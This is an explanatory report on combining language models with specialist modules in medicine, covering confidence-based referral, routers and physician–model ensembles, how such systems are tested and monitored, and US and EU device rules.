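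| Training method | 1% tolerance, without | 1% tolerance, with | 2% tolerance, without | 2% tolerance, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.0% | 60.3% | 45.9% | 39.2% |
| ReDoubt | 67.4% | 55.3% | 43.1% | 36.3% |
| CoCA | 98.7% | 71.7% | 98.7% | 51.2% |
| DCPO | 82.9% | 77.4% | 82.9% | 33.3% |

DCPO's drop in deferrals from 82.9% to 33.3% is the largest in the table, and its accuracy stayed level with that of deferring everything. Deferrals probably fell because CalibSFT spread out DCPO's stated confidence. On mathematics, about 59% of DCPO's answers had the same confidence without CalibSFT, so a threshold had to keep or defer all of them together. With CalibSFT, the largest such group was about 22%. This clustering would also explain why doubling the tolerance made no difference without CalibSFT. At the stricter tolerance, though, CalibSFT reduced DCPO's deferrals by only 5.5 points.

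CalibSFT fixes the narrow range of scores, but much of the overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks remains. The training used only mathematics. On general questions, CalibSFT without reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model became worse at ranking its answers. Reinforcement learning made up for this in most cases. Even so, when Wang and colleagues required an error rate of at most 20% on general questions, the models could answer only 17% to 23% of them, compared with 0% without CalibSFT and 54.5% with a perfect ranking.

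### Learning when to reject

Another approach leaves the answering model unchanged and trains a second, much smaller model to predict the first one's errors. *DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) does this for medical images. Three or five networks classify the same image, and the system averages their probabilities. A small gate receives the highest class probability from that average and a measure of the networks' disagreement, and estimates the chance that the answer is wrong. The gate learns from held-out images with known answers. If its estimate exceeds a threshold, the system refers the image to a doctor.

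Across twelve collections of scans and X-rays, DEGRE reduced the error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, by 68.2% compared with an ordinary confidence threshold. Some of these tests were tiny. The published percentages for bleeds on head CT scans imply 30 test images, of which the five-network system misread three. Both methods caught one of the three errors, but DEGRE referred two images and the ordinary threshold referred five.

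Nguyen Hong and colleagues' explanation, that the gate combines confidence with disagreement, is doubtful. Their disagreement measure is the entropy of the *averaged* probabilities. Two networks at 0.95 and 0.45 average 0.70, as do two networks at 0.70, so the measure is the same for both pairs although only the first pair disagrees. With two classes, the confidence determines the entropy, so the entropy adds no information. On such tasks, the gate can improve the ranking only by placing some confident answers below less confident ones, and that pattern may not hold on new images. A gate that received each network's own probability could detect disagreement.

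DEGRE chooses which answers to refer, including some that an ordinary threshold would let through. It doesn't make the networks more accurate, and Nguyen Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the patients or scanners can harm its performance. The gate also needs errors to learn from, and an ensemble that is right on 99% of 400 held-out images provides only four.

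## Do combined systems beat their best single module?

Combined systems usually beat the language model at their centre, but often only because the other modules give it information it lacks. Beating the best single module is a stricter test. Trained routers have done so on chest X-rays, but simple routers and voting often do not.

### A cancer agent built on GPT-4

In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 to specialist modules. Three image models predict genetic features of a tumour that affect its treatment, such as *KRAS* and *BRAF* mutations, from pathology slides. For scans, GPT-4 can call MedSAM, which outlines tumours, or GPT-4 Vision, which writes a radiology report. It can also use a calculator, search Google and PubMed, and look up mutations in OncoKB, a curated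 cancer database. GPT-4 chooses the tools itself, then retrieves passages from about 6,800 medical documents and writes an answer with citations. In one case, it outlined a tumour on successive scans, calculated that the tumour had grown by a factor of 3.89 and looked up the patient's mutations.

The test used 20 simulated patients, mostly with detailed histories and images, and four medical experts graded the answers.

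| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Required tool calls that the agent made successfully | 56 of 64 | 87.5% |
| Correct statements | 223 of 245 | 91.0% |
| Harmful statements | 6 of 245 | 2.4% |
| Citations that supported the statement | 194 of 257 | 75.5% |
| Expected points that the agent covered | 95 of 109 | 87.2% |
| Expected points that GPT-4 alone covered | 33 of 109 | 30.3% |

The paper's abstract describes 91.0% as the share of cases with correct conclusions, and the rise from 30.3% to 87.2% as an improvement in decision accuracy. In the detailed results, however, 91.0% is a share of statements, and the other two figures are shares of the points that the experts expected in the answers. None of these figures measures how many patients would have received the right treatment.

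Twenty cases are enough to show that a gap of 57 points is probably real, but not that a system is safe. A system that makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in ten has a 12% chance of making none in 20 cases. The test is also too small to distinguish between two good systems, because the difference between 16 and 18 right answers could easily be chance.

The comparison also favours the agent, because GPT-4 alone had no tools or retrieved documents. The result shows that the extra information helped, but not that GPT-4 weighed the modules well or that every module was necessary. Ferber and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and note that they had no correct outlines to check MedSAM's against.

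GPT-4 has also long been superseded, so the 30.3% is a poor estimate of what a current model could do alone. The choice of controlling model mattered at the time. With the same tools, the open model Llama-3 70B completed 39.1% of the required calls and Mixtral 8x7B only 7.8%.

### Physicians and language models together

A much larger study, *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), combined physicians with language models rather than image models. It used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each listed the five most likely diagnoses for the same cases. A program then matched different wordings of the same disease to a single code.

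The combined score of diagnosis $d$ depends on its rank $r_j(d)$ in each contributor's list and on the contributor's weight $w_j$:

$$S(d) = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{r_j(d)}$$

A contributor who doesn't list the diagnosis adds nothing to its score. Suppose a physician with a weight of 2 puts a lung clot first for the breathless patient. One language model, with a weight of 3, puts pneumonia first and a clot second. Another, with a weight of 2, puts heart failure first and a clot second. The clot scores 2 + 1.5 + 1 = 4.5, pneumonia 3 and heart failure 2, so the group ranks the clot first although neither model did.

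The system learns the weights from a fifth of the cases and uses the rest for testing. Every weight starts at 1, and after each training case it grows by

$$s_j \times \frac{n - \sum_i s_i}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of contributors and, in the simplest version, $s_j$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In a group of three, a contributor who alone is right gains 2/3, but if all three are right, nobody gains anything. The rule therefore rewards being right when others are wrong. All the physicians share one weight, because many of them diagnosed only a few cases.

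Groups of physicians and language models outperformed physicians alone and language models alone. Adding a single physician improved the results of every language model, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. Combining only the language models helped less. The group of five models included the right diagnosis in its top five more often than any single model, but ranked it first only as often as the best model did.

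Zöller and colleagues attribute the difference to physicians and language models making different errors. The models failed to list the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, and could therefore supply the missing diagnosis in at least a tenth of all cases. The models agreed with one another more than with the physicians, especially when the models were wrong. When physicians and models were combined, their wrong diagnoses were more scattered, so the right one could collect more points.

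The cases were selected partly for their teaching value, and Zöller and colleagues consider the measured improvement an upper limit on what a clinic could expect. The models are also old, and adding physicians helped the best model least, so the benefit could be smaller with current models. Still, the result supports choosing modules that make different errors instead of adding another language model of the same kind.

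### RadAgent and its base model

*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent that reports on chest CT scans with CT-Chat, the model that writes the agent's first draft directly from a 3D scan. The agent, also called RadAgent, runs on a language model with 14 billion parameters. It works through a checklist of nine categories of finding and uses ten tools to verify or correct the draft. For example, it can outline fluid around a lung, select the slice where the fluid covers the largest area and query another image model about that slice.

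Both systems had to report 18 common findings. Macro-F1 gives each finding equal weight, while micro-F1 pools all the findings, so more frequent ones count more. The F1 figures in the table are approximate values derived from the published gains.

| Measure | CT-Chat | RadAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 16.4 | 22.2 |
| Micro-F1 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| Right findings kept despite a false hint | 58.9% | 83.7% |

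A macro-F1 of 22 out of 100 is still low, even after a relative gain of 35.4%. RadAgent's resistance to false hints is more impressive. When the request for a report included a false suggestion, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification", RadAgent kept its correct answer much more often.

Access to the tools did not explain all of the improvement. Before training, RadAgent already had a higher macro-F1 than CT-Chat, but its micro-F1 was lower on scans from another hospital. After reinforcement learning, its micro-F1 on those scans was higher than CT-Chat's. Part of the training reward was the F1 score on the same 18 findings, so RadAgent may also have benefited from being trained on the measure used to test it.

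CT-Chat may not be the best single module, either. One of RadAgent's tools is a classifier that estimates the probability of each of these 18 findings. The main comparison doesn't include that classifier on its own, so RadAgent's advantage over CT-Chat doesn't show that it beats each of its modules.

### The best module as the standard

Saha, Strong and colleagues (2026) made the stricter comparison in *Picking the Right Specialist*, using ToolSelect, a router for chest X-ray models. ToolSelect has 16 to 64 examples of each model's past answers. For a new image and question, it gives the most weight to similar examples, combines this record with each model's current output and selects one model. The table shows the results for 13 models on multiple-choice questions.

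| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 46.5% |
| Ten other routers | 24.3% to 63.7% |
| Best single model | 63.2% |
| ToolSelect | 72.0% |
| Oracle | 96.5% |

Nine of the ten other routers did worse than the best single model. The tenth, which scored 63.7%, simply uses the model with the highest overall ranking.

ToolSelect's lead was much larger on disease detection. Its F1 was 43.8% on one collection of X-rays and 59.9% on another, while the best individual models scored 13.4% and 24.8%. But Saha and colleagues trained the router on other images from the same two collections, while the disease models had mostly learned from different sources. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on those collections. A fairer comparison would also adapt the best disease model to them.

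Other trained systems have beaten their best tools by smaller margins, 3.6 points for TEA-CXA and 7.5 for CSRL. Combined systems still fall far short of their oracles. ToolSelect closed about a quarter of the gap between its best model and the oracle, and Med-TrustRouter closed a similar share of the gap between its direct answer and the oracle.

Small choices, such as how to count ties, can decide whether a simple combination beats its best module. The majority vote that beat CSRL's best tool counted ties as "no disease". When Gan and colleagues counted them as "disease" instead, accuracy fell to 0.709, below the best tool's 0.747. A hospital might still prefer to count ties as "disease" if the disease is dangerous to miss.

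### Do stronger general models make the other modules unnecessary?

*CHD-Bench* (Krishnan P, Vasu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a strong general model can replace some specialists. It tested models on 247 CT and MRI scans covering 38 types of congenital heart disease. The general models had no special training or diagnostic rules for the task, but they could use ordinary medical viewing software to move through slices, rotate the heart in 3D and measure distances.

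| System | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon with the viewing software | 0.56 |
| Best open-weight general model with the same software | 0.31 |
| Image classifier fitted to the heart defects | 0.26 |
| Three medical models that read whole 3D scans | 0.03 to 0.07 |

The software included a segmentation module that outlined the heart's chambers and main arteries. Removing it lowered Gemini's score by only one point. Letting Gemini choose its own views, instead of giving it fixed pictures, raised the score by 4 to 20 points. Better access to the original scan therefore helped much more than the segmentation module's interpretation of it.

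Gemini was not good enough to replace a doctor. On one of the collections, it found an average of 72% of defects across the defect types, the same as an earlier system based on handwritten rules, while clinicians found 91%. The specialist classifier was also a weak baseline, because many defect types had only a few training examples.

A specialised model can still outperform general models when it is trained on far more data. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly one million brain imaging studies. It outperformed leading general models at locating and describing abnormalities, making diagnoses and writing reports, including on data from other countries. The paper suggests using such models as modules that supply findings to a broader clinical system. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*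 (2026) examined a smaller task, checking whether two medical images line up. Models tuned for the task matched or beat leading general models, but did worse when the task changed.

Medical training alone does not make a model a useful specialist. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test on real online consultations, every medical model ranked below the leading general models. Most of those medical models could read only text, and adding patients' pictures raised the leading models' scores by 14 to 20 points. But text-based tests give much the same result. In *OpenTumorBoard* (2026), where models answered as specialists in discussions of cancer patients, the best medical model, Meditron3-70B, only matched a general model with 14 billion parameters. The best general model scored 3.43 out of 5, so neither kind was close to replacing the specialists.

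Another module could correct a model's weakness at finding abnormalities. *ABRA* (2026) tested models on radiology tasks, either with the right findings supplied or with only the images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 at recording the findings when it received them, but 0.02 when it had to find them itself. On assigning a standard category to breast images, the scores were 1.00 and 0.64. A real image model would help less than these perfect findings did. Newer models may also need less help, as the results on heart defects suggest.

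A trained combination can beat a strong general model even when none of its tools can do so alone. In the tests of CSRL, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had an accuracy of 0.750, almost the same as the best tool. CSRL reached 0.822 with a much smaller language model. The strongest medical model working alone reached 0.789, so CSRL led the best single system by 3.3 percentage points. All these models are older than Gemini 4 Argon.

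Other modules supply facts or calculations. General ability can't replace a test result that the model has never received. *TRACER* (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash access to progressively more information about hospital patients. The model's accuracy rose from 39.3% with only text to 69.9% with a timeline, reports and electronic records added, and to 76.9% with a video tool as well. On questions that needed only the records, access to them raised accuracy from 38.5% to 100%.

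Language models can also be more accurate when a program does the calculations or applies fixed scoring rules. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), a small model was right 86.7% of the time when it extracted the inputs and a program did the calculation, compared with 69.5% when the model had to produce the result itself. In *Precision oncology*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system for scoring the cancer risk of masses near the ovaries. Accuracy improved when a language model extracted features from the report and a program applied the scoring rules. A stronger language model might do the arithmetic correctly by itself, but fixed rules would still be easier to audit.

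The evidence is less favourable for adding literature searches and more copies of a language model. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (de Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) used the cases of 72 real patients to compare models working alone with models that could search the literature and with teams of models that divided up the treatment plan. Another language model graded the plans against criteria based partly on the treating doctors' decisions.

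The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with helpers it created itself and a separate fact-checker, earned 59.4% of the available points, but the newest models scored close together. Search made the older Gemini 2.5 Flash worse, while newer models seemed better at using tools and coordinating helpers. Stronger models may therefore benefit more from some additions, provided they can judge the results.

The plans still needed a doctor's review after fact-checking. An oncologist found 75 errors in ten plans from one of the top systems, including 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations. Each review took 95 minutes on average, so reviewing could easily take up the time the system was supposed to save a hospital.

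A designer can also put specialist knowledge into one model instead of connecting several. *Super-Generalist* (2026) used specialists' knowledge to train a general model for CT scans. On a test of abdominal diseases, the model reached an average AUROC of 90.1%, 3.4 points above its strongest competitor. Such a model needs no router during use, but replacing one outdated specialist may require training the whole model further.

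### Results outside medicine

Results on business tasks are also mixed. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that answer questions using databases, documents and web searches. In the combined version, a planner requests evidence that specialist agents must return. This raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 37 to 47 points on tests where it often answered without using tools. For models that already investigated carefully, the combined version lowered accuracy by 5 points and cost 1.7 times as much.

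Extra computation did not explain most of GPT-5.5's gain, since making a single GPT-5.5 agent act before answering, or use as many calls as the team, closed at most 37% of the gap. The single agent tended to look up one thing and then repeat its original answer. How much a model gained depended more on this tendency than on its initial accuracy. In one comparison, GPT-5.5 started at 21% and gained 35 points, while a Gemini model started at 25% and gained less than one point.

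In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), dividing work between a planning agent and an executing agent helped weaker models modestly. The advantage almost disappeared with Claude Opus 4.6, and a single agent was consistently more cost-efficient. Both agents used the same model and tools, so the second added no new source of information.

A combined system can also be worthwhile without being more accurate. UCCI's cascade saved money at a small loss of accuracy, which is reasonable when the task is finding photographs. In lending or driving, a designer would have to compare the harm from the extra errors with the money saved.

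### Trials and use in practice

None of the studies discussed so far is a prospective trial of a system that uses a confidence-based router to combine a language model, a knowledge graph, a rules engine and image models, and none documents such a system in routine use. A prospective trial would test the system on new patients as they arrive and could show whether it changes doctors' decisions and patients' health.

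The main results for combined systems come from simulated patients, written cases or stored scans. Gan and colleagues list prospective tests with doctors as future work, and Zöller and colleagues propose testing whether a group's recommendation improves the decision of the physician responsible for the patient.

The closest examples in practice have only some features of a system that routes or weights specialised modules by confidence. The British ADHD system doesn't use confidence scores to refer patients, while RouteNLP's pilot and ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations involved only language models.

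## How should such a system be tested, monitored and overseen?

A hospital can't use separate test reports on each module to work out how accurate the combined system will be. Suppose two modules are each right on 80 of 100 patients. If they fail on the same 20 patients, any router that selects between them gets 80 right. If they never fail on the same patient, the router can get anywhere from 60 to 100 right, depending on which module it picks for the 40 patients on whom they disagree.

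Components that work separately can also fail when combined. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, a study from October 2026, describes such a fault in its own test programs. One program cut each answer down to its last sentence before another searched it for the correct phrase, so the second program missed the phrase if it was in an earlier sentence. Fixing this raised the larger model's measured accuracy from 12% to 28% on a small sample. The fault had produced no error message and only made the models look weak. A test should therefore run from the raw notes and scan through to the treatment decision.

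### What to compare the router with

| Alternative, on the same patients | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Best single module for every case | Whether the other modules improve the decisions |
| Fixed weights | Whether setting weights case by case beats one setting for everyone |
| Random routing at equal cost | Whether the router picks the right cases or merely uses the expensive module more |
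| Oracle | How much a perfect router could still add |

The designer should choose the best module and fit the fixed weights on development data, then test everything on fresh cases. Untuned equal weights are too easy to beat as a baseline. Random routing serves as a control, as the equal-size random filter did for the checker of tool results.

The October study made most of these comparisons on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model with 1 billion parameters answered each question ten times. If the answers differed too much in meaning, as measured by semantic entropy, the system passed the question to a model with 12 billion parameters.

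| Method, on 250 questions | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Small model only | 37.2% |
| Large model only | 48.4% |
| Random escalation of 56% of questions | 43.5% |
| Escalation of 56% by semantic entropy | 52.8% |
| Oracle | 57.2% |

The router beat the large model because it did not escalate some questions that only the small model got right. But 56% was the best of the escalation rates reported on these same 250 questions, so the router's lead of 11 right answers could shrink on new ones.

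### Does the score measure more than difficulty?

On GSM8K, semantic entropy identified the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. It did almost as well on made-up arithmetic exercises, with 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. On the exercises, however, a simple rule did about as well, with 0.839 and 0.830, without needing semantic entropy's ten samples per question. The rule multiplied the number of digits by the number of operations, both visible in the question.

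GSM8K questions don't reveal their difficulty so plainly. The study instead counted the calculation steps in the reference solution, which a working router would not have. Even this count reached only 0.649, so semantic entropy did contain information about the particular question. A hospital could run a similar check by comparing a confidence score with a count of the patient's existing diseases.

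The study's other checks catch different mistakes.

| Check | Mistake it catches | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| State what the score should predict | Treating doubt about one model as the gain from using another | On GSM8K, the AUROC was 0.871 for the small model's errors but 0.734 for whether escalation would help |
| Measure the oracle's lead over the large model | Testing where no router could do much better | The lead was 2.1 points on the arithmetic exercises and 8.8 on GSM8K |
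| Charge for producing the score | Reporting a saving that doesn't exist | With ten samples, routing cost 39% more than always using the large model |
| Repeat the run | Mistaking chance for a result | New samples for the same 96 exercises changed the AUROC by 0.037 |

The cost check uses a short formula. If one answer from the small model costs 1, one from the large model costs $\gamma$, and the system draws $k$ samples and escalates a share $r$ of questions, the average cost per question is

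$$k + r\gamma$$

With $k = 10$, $r = 0.56$ and $\gamma = 12$, the cost is 16.7, compared with 12 for the large model alone. Five samples ranked the small model's errors about as well as ten. With five samples and an escalation rate of 55%, the cost fell to 11.6 and accuracy was 52.0%, so the router was cheaper and more accurate than the large model.

The researchers also used the difficulty check to predict where a score that takes less compute would fail. The score is based on how the large model did on similar past questions, and it predicted the model's success on the arithmetic exercises with an AUROC of 0.908. But the "similar" exercises were nearly always as difficult as the new one, so the researchers expected the score to fail where a question's wording doesn't reveal its difficulty. On GSM8K, its AUROC was 0.518, close to chance.

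The favourable result for semantic entropy comes from one set of mathematics questions and one pair of models, so this score is less likely than the checks to work in a hospital.

### Fault tests

A fault test removes, corrupts or rescales one module's output and measures how the final decision changes. The table shows this test applied to the image model's output for the breathless patient. The system starts from even prior odds and multiplies them by the odds from each of the three modules.

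| Fault | Image model's output | Combined probability of a clot | Treat at a threshold of 0.20? | Treat at a threshold of 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.85 | Yes | Yes |
| Removed | None | 0.39 | Yes | No |
| Corrupted, with another patient's result | 0.10 | 0.07 | No | No |
| Rescaled, with doubled log-odds | 0.99 | 0.98 | Yes | Yes |

Rescaling doesn't change this patient's treatment, but it would change treatment for others. If the image model's output had been 0.70, the combined probability would have been 0.60. Doubling the image model's log-odds would raise the combined probability to 0.78, enough to start treatment at the higher threshold. Testing the image model's accuracy separately would miss this fault, because rescaling doesn't change its answers or their ranking.

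A fault test should therefore run many patients' cases, including some near the threshold, through the system both with and without the fault. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a test with this paired design, in which language models answered 400 exam questions with a neutral prompt and again with three misleading ones. For a treatment system, testers should report the added expected loss and the share of harmful changes that the system referred to a doctor. They should also delete the bleeding record to see whether the rules engine returns "unknown" or allows the drug.

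### What to record for each patient

| Record | Use |
|---|---|
| Versions of the modules, router, prompts, rules and thresholds | Tracing a drop in accuracy to an update |
| What each module received, and what was missing | Rerunning the case and finding evidence that the system counted twice |
| Every module's raw output, even if the router ignored it | Refitting the router |
| The router's choice or weights, and the combined probability | Recalibrating the final score |
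| Predicted harm, decision threshold and the result of each rule | Telling a wrong probability from a wrong threshold |
| The doctor's judgement before and after reading the advice | Measuring over-reliance |
| The outcome, who checked it and why | Correcting for outcomes that nobody checked |

With these records, a hospital can try a new referral threshold on old cases. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *READY or Not* that such a replay works if the policy only decides whether to accept a finished answer or send it to a human. If a doctor can step in halfway and change what the system does next, the old records don't show what would have happened, and the hospital has to run or simulate the cases again.

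Confirmed outcomes can take weeks, so daily monitoring must rely on earlier signs, such as the referral rate, how often the router picks each module, and each module's average score. Such a sign exposed a serious fault in the October study. The lookup method converted past questions into numbers with one model and, by mistake, new questions with another. In the worse of two runs with this fault, the router's ranking was worse than chance. The researchers noticed only because the similarity between new and past questions had dropped to between 0.01 and 0.03, and they then added an automatic warning.

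### Updating one module

A router's estimates apply to the module versions it was fitted on. If the router has learned not to use the image model on blurred scans and the supplier then fixes that weakness, the router will still not use the image model on those scans, and patients will not benefit from the fix. Fitted weights can also become wrong after an update. Modules with overlapping evidence share the weight, so updating the image model can make the language model's weight wrong too.

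The safe order is to run the new version alongside the old one without using the new version's output, refit the router and the final calibration curve on the records from that run, freeze everything, and test the whole system on later patients. The October study did not test whether a router still works after a similar model replaces one of the two it chooses between. It notes that if the router doesn't, the work of using it includes retraining it after every change.

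### Outcomes that nobody checks

A hospital learns the most about the patients it chose to investigate. Suppose the system gives each of 1,000 patients a clot probability of 0.10, and 100 of them have a clot, so the score is correct. Doctors mostly scan the patients with a swollen leg.

| Patients | Number | With a clot | Scanned | Clots found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swollen leg | 200 | 80 | 160 | 64 |
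| No swollen leg | 800 | 20 | 40 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 65 |

Of the 200 scanned patients, 65 (32.5%) had a clot. If the hospital recalibrated on these cases alone, it would raise the score from 0.10 to 0.325. That is above the ordinary treatment threshold of 0.20, so all 1,000 patients would get blood thinners, 900 of them needlessly.

If the hospital knows each patient's chance $\pi_i$ of a scan, it can correct the bias by counting every confirmed case $1/\pi_i$ times:

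$$\text{estimated share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{scanned}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here $N$ is the number of all patients and $y_i$ is 1 for a clot and 0 otherwise. Doctors scanned 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, so the estimate is (64/0.80 + 1/0.05)/1,000 = 0.10, which is correct. But it depends heavily on the single clot found in the second group, which counts as 20 patients. If the scans had found none or two, the estimate would have been 0.08 or 0.12. The correction fails if doctors chose whom to scan for a reason nobody recorded, or never scanned some kinds of patient. Following up a random sample of the unscanned patients after three months would give better data without exposing them to extra radiation.

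Treatment decisions also hide outcomes. If the system withholds blood thinners from patients with a high predicted bleeding risk, the hospital never learns whether the drug would have made them bleed. A model that exaggerates the risk for these patients can go uncorrected for years. Running all the modules on every patient doesn't help, because the missing information is the result of a treatment the patient didn't get. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a trial or a hospital that withholds the drug at a different risk threshold.

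### Testing the doctor and the system together

Referral protects patients only if the doctor catches the error. Yet most radiology studies test algorithms on their own, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026).

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports on an exception, which a team at Seoul National University Hospital published in the journal *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases. As RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* describes the design, they first worked alone and then with one of two randomly assigned models. GPT-5, which received radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right in 76% of cases. GPT-4o, which received the images themselves, was right in 27%. (AuntMinnie credits the written descriptions with the difference, but the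 models were different too.)

| Factor | Result | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Higher model confidence | Better use of the model's advice | 3.82 |
| Greater reader expertise | Better use of the model's advice | 2.06 |
| Better-written rationale | Rejecting a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better-written rationale | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| Greater reader expertise | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
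| Higher reader confidence | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

An odds ratio of 1.71 would raise a 40% chance of accepting a wrong suggestion to 53%. In one case, the model mistook a benign-looking type of tumour for a sarcoma but gave a persuasive rationale, and four of five readers accepted the diagnosis.

The result for model confidence probably wouldn't hold for a module that is confidently wrong. The study was also small, and its cases came from a teaching collection, so the odds ratios may differ in routine work.

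A hospital could test its reviewers by mixing suggestions known to be wrong into practice cases and counting how many they catch. The results on expertise also support sending a doubtful scan to a specialist in that kind of image when staff have time.

A system's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much human review it needs. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI agents on 750 audit questions about patient records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had failed after a CT scan. For each agent, they chose the policy that reached 76% accuracy on development cases with the least human review, then tested it unchanged on held-out cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases. These policies also need to be compared with random review. If reviewers were always right, checking a random 29.6% of Sonnet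 5's cases would raise its accuracy to about 81%, so reaching 76% doesn't prove that its confidence helped identify errors.

A module's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it recognises which cases to pass to a human. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a test of 16 models on 200 radiology cases. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at recognising which cases to pass on.

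### US medical-device rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device but exempts some decision support for doctors. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that software that analyses medical images can't use the exemption, so the system in the running case would not qualify. Removing the image model might not be enough, because the doctor must also be able to understand the basis of an exempt system's recommendation, and use in time-critical decisions counts against the exemption, according to Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* (2026).

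The manufacturer has to validate the device for its intended use. Since February 2026, US quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Under that standard, if the intended use requires connecting the device to others, the manufacturer must validate them while connected. It also has to control its suppliers, and it remains responsible for the finished device even if it buys a module from one of them. If one function of a product is exempt, the FDA may still assess how that function affects the regulated ones.

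A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. A manufacturer can avoid repeated submissions by getting advance approval for a predetermined change control plan. Knobbe Martens describes such a plan as a document that sets out the planned modifications and how the manufacturer will assess them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives non-binding advice on these plans. For a combined system, a sensible plan would include refitting and retesting the router after each module update.

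US device law doesn't require a human to approve every decision. In 2018, the FDA authorised a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images.

The rules for language models are less settled. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. MedTech Dive reported in April that the agency planned to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

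### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, because an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists credit scoring in the first group and medical devices in the second. The EU's medical device regulation already requires that, when a device is intended for use with other devices, the whole combination be safe.

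Once the duties apply, the provider of a high-risk system must test it against metrics set in advance, make it log events automatically and make it resilient to errors and faults. If the system keeps learning during use, the provider must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs. Recalibrating only on patients who were scanned could create such a loop.

The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override or stop it. A hospital that uses the system must assign this oversight to competent, trained staff and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

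The provider is whoever sells the system or puts it into service under its own name, so a hospital that assembles its own system from bought modules could be the provider. It can also become the provider by substantially modifying someone else's high-risk system. A modification is substantial if it wasn't planned for in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. The original assessment should therefore cover planned module updates and router refits.

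When modules come from different suppliers, the Act requires the provider and each supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. For a routed system, the agreement should cover access to raw scores and notice before every update, because the provider needs both to refit the router in time.
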